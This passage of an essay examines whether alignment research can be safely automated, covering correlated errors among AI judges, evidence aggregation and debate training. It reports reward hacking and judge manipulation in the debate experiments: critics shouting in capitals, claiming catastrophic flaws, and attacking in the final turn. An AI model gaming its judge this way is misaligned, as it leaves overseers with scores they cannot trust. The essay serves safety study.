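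- Arguments people can't follow: making a superhuman system safe may require ideas that no human reviewer understands.

Optimisation pressure can make a clean review record misleading. Suppose 10% of an agent's studies contain a serious mistake, and reviewers can spot half of those mistakes. If training removes only the mistakes they can spot, the error rate falls to 5%. The research has improved, but reviewers no longer find any mistakes and may conclude that none remain.

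Volume is a problem even if agents make no more mistakes per study than people do. If 2% of studies have a serious hidden flaw, an assessment based on 50 studies will include about one flawed study, and one based on 5,000 will include about 100. The number of pairs of studies that might share a mistake rises from 1,225 to about 12.5 million, which is more than any reviewer can consider.

### Adding up nine studies

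Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and nine studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3⁹ to 1, or 19,683 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the same agents ran all nine studies with similar methods, so that together the studies provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. The odds that the model is safe are then 3², or 9 to 1, which leaves a 10% chance that it isn't. The individual results are the same in both cases, and all of them could be correct.

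The figure of two is illustrative, though it is close to what Kohli measured for a panel of nine AI judges. Kohli's formula for effective votes also shows what further studies would add. Nine studies are worth two if the average correlation between their errors is 0.4375. With that correlation, n studies give odds of

3^(n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.4375)) to 1

This is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of studies is equally correlated, and a rough guide otherwise. However many studies there are, together they provide no more evidence than about 2.3 independent ones (1/0.4375).

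A shared assumption can have a similar effect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do. Suppose such an assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, an unsafe model passes every study as easily as a safe one. The odds after n studies are then 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3ⁿ) to 1, which can't exceed 10 to 1.

| Number of studies | Independent | Correlation of 0.4375 | 10% chance of a shared wrong assumption |
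|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 9 | 19,683 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 90 | More than 10⁴² to 1 | 11.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 900 | Practically certain | 12.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Going from nine studies to 900 of the same kind raises the probability of safety from 90% to 92.5% in the third column. One additional study that was independent of the first nine would raise it to 96%. In the last column, the best use of time is to test the assumption. Reducing the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1% raises the odds after nine studies from 10:1 to almost 100:1.

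Nobody knows these numbers for alignment research. Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as a shared interpretability tool. Others appear only when something changes. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this couldn't happen would fail at once. An average correlation can also mislead. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of AI judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

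### Why later research may come too late

In most sciences, a mistaken consensus lasts until someone tests it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned this idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake misdirected research for decades, but it was not dangerous.

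A safety assessment is different because a developer acts on it. Its decisive test is the release of the model, and by the time a mistake in the assessment shows, the model may already be doing harm. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with research that aims to make AI more capable. Researchers can try again if a hidden mistake ruins a training run, but they may not be able to if the mistake is in the case for releasing a dangerous model.

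This argument is weaker for current models, whose failures developers can usually survive and learn from. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test methods on such models, but point out that these may not work on models that exceed human ability. In a June 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving likewise says that companies' plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once systems go from human-level to superhuman. Much therefore depends on whether agents learn to make the difficult judgements while developers can still recover from mistakes.

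### Try many things, then filter

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues that people only need to build agents that are as good as human researchers at alignment research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Those agents can then work out how to align a superhuman system. Because the first such agents would work at about a human level, researchers could still read and understand their work.

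Leike suggests that agents with poor research judgement could try many ideas, including ones an expert would dismiss. People could then filter the findings and have agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also argues that much alignment work already has a measurable target, such as the performance gap recovered or the results of automated audits. In his view, decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of researchers' time, so automating the engineering alone would save a lot of work.

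The experiments by Anthropic and its collaborators support this where there is a good way to score results. For example, the best method from their April run also worked on maths and, less well, on coding. But replication does little to expose a mistake that all the agents tend to make. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance. A team might choose its measure of honesty in an afternoon and then spend months on experiments that depend on it.

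In reply to Leike's essay, Pfau made a related objection that a field relying on one model or a few similar ones would lose much of human science's ability to correct itself. Human science has this ability because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Pfau added that a project involves too many small judgement calls, such as what to plot or which patterns to mention, for anyone to check them all.

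Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to adjust the agents' instructions when they noticed a shared error. Leike also thought most of the small judgement calls don't matter much, which is probably true of how an agent lays out its code or labels a chart. But a decision to leave out some of a model's transcripts can look just as routine yet reverse the conclusion, and a reviewer may not know in advance which decision to check.

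The essay concedes that Anthropic's research on overseeing capable models focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress, which is the point that matters most to Bowkis and colleagues.

### Judging the process as well as the result

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader deciding whether to trust a textbook on string theory can try to follow the physics, or look into who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements use both. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't have made it up. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

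Researchers can examine agents in the same way. They can train an agent on easy problems, see whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still check, and use the trend to estimate how it will do on problems they can't check. They can also use interpretability tools to look for signs of deception. This evidence applies to all of an agent's studies, so it could reduce the 10% chance of a shared failure in the table far more than another study would. However, a mistake about the agent would also affect every study it produced.

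Carlsmith is optimistic about automating much of alignment research because a lot of it resembles other empirical science. Researchers have tested, for instance, whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The result needs interpretation, but other people can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations, often within days. Scientists have a good record of judging this kind of work, but a much weaker one in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can only think and argue. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

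Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it may seem. He regards a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, as partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. That step would remain even if agents did every experiment well. The disagreement is mainly about the experiments, which Carlsmith thinks people can judge about as well as they judge biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues think the experiments contain many small judgements that people can't check reliably.

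### Breaking the question into parts

One proposed remedy is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. Some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of people without training in physics could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely they divided the task.

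Recombining the answers brings back the aggregation problem. If an assessment depends on nine claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all nine are true is 63% if they are independent. If nobody knows how the errors overlap, that chance could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

### Debate

In debate training, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The proposer gets a reward for convincing the judge, and the critic gets one if the judge rejects the answer. Researchers hope that a flaw is easier to recognise once the critic has pointed it out.

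*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind on maths problems with known answers. When they trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. This is direct evidence of optimisation pressure, though the judge was an AI, not a person. With a critic, accuracy levelled off above the earlier peak. The improvement was about 45% of what the team could have gained by training on the correct answers.

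But the critic learned to manipulate the judge too, by writing in capital letters and declaring that solutions had catastrophic flaws. In early trials that didn't limit the length of its criticisms, accuracy collapsed. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), a project that aims to improve automated alignment researchers, found a similar problem in runs with one random seed. The proposals got better while the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In one version, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

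More rounds of debate may make the judge harder to exploit, as they did in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). However, improving both debaters in that study worked no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic.

These experiments all used problems with checkable answers, but an overall safety assessment has no such answer. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what the method still needs, including good human input, assurance that training explores enough strategies, and a way to handle arguments so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Even with these, by its account, debate combined with continued training would probably be sufficient only where the stakes are low.

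### Reviewers that make different mistakes

A developer could also look for reviewers whose errors overlap less, but Hossain and colleagues found that using models from different companies helped little. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each model was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.41 independent judges. If each model's verdict favoured "safe" by 3 to 1, their agreement would give odds of about 4.7 to 1, instead of the 27 to 1 that three independent judges would give.

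Mixing strong and weak models worked better by this measure. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Weaker models make different mistakes partly because they make more of them, and they may not understand advanced alignment research well enough to review it.

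Different kinds of evidence may be more useful than different reviewers. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving, Pfau and others announced in June 2026, plans to have agents work on both mathematical theory and experiments, so a false result would have to pass two very different checks. The proofs will concern simplified versions of real systems, so they can't be conclusive on their own. Resolution is investing heavily in automation even though two of its founders helped write the paper about the dangers of automation, and it says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

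### Training on tasks that people can check

Another approach is to train agents on tasks that can be checked and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that can't. For example, researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing, and researchers who can't evaluate the new tests won't find out.

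Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether such skills carry over by using research projects that finished after the agent's training data ends. Non-experts could supervise the agent, and experts who know the outcome could check whether the supervision worked. This would give evidence about which methods help people judge work beyond their own expertise. It would not fully answer the question for superhuman research, because no expert would know the outcome.

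They also propose dealing with volume directly through "compactification," in which an agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. The agent would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would have much less to read and fewer correlations to consider. But if the original studies all made the same mistake, the agent would score well by reproducing it, so someone would still have to test the new studies against evidence from outside the original research.
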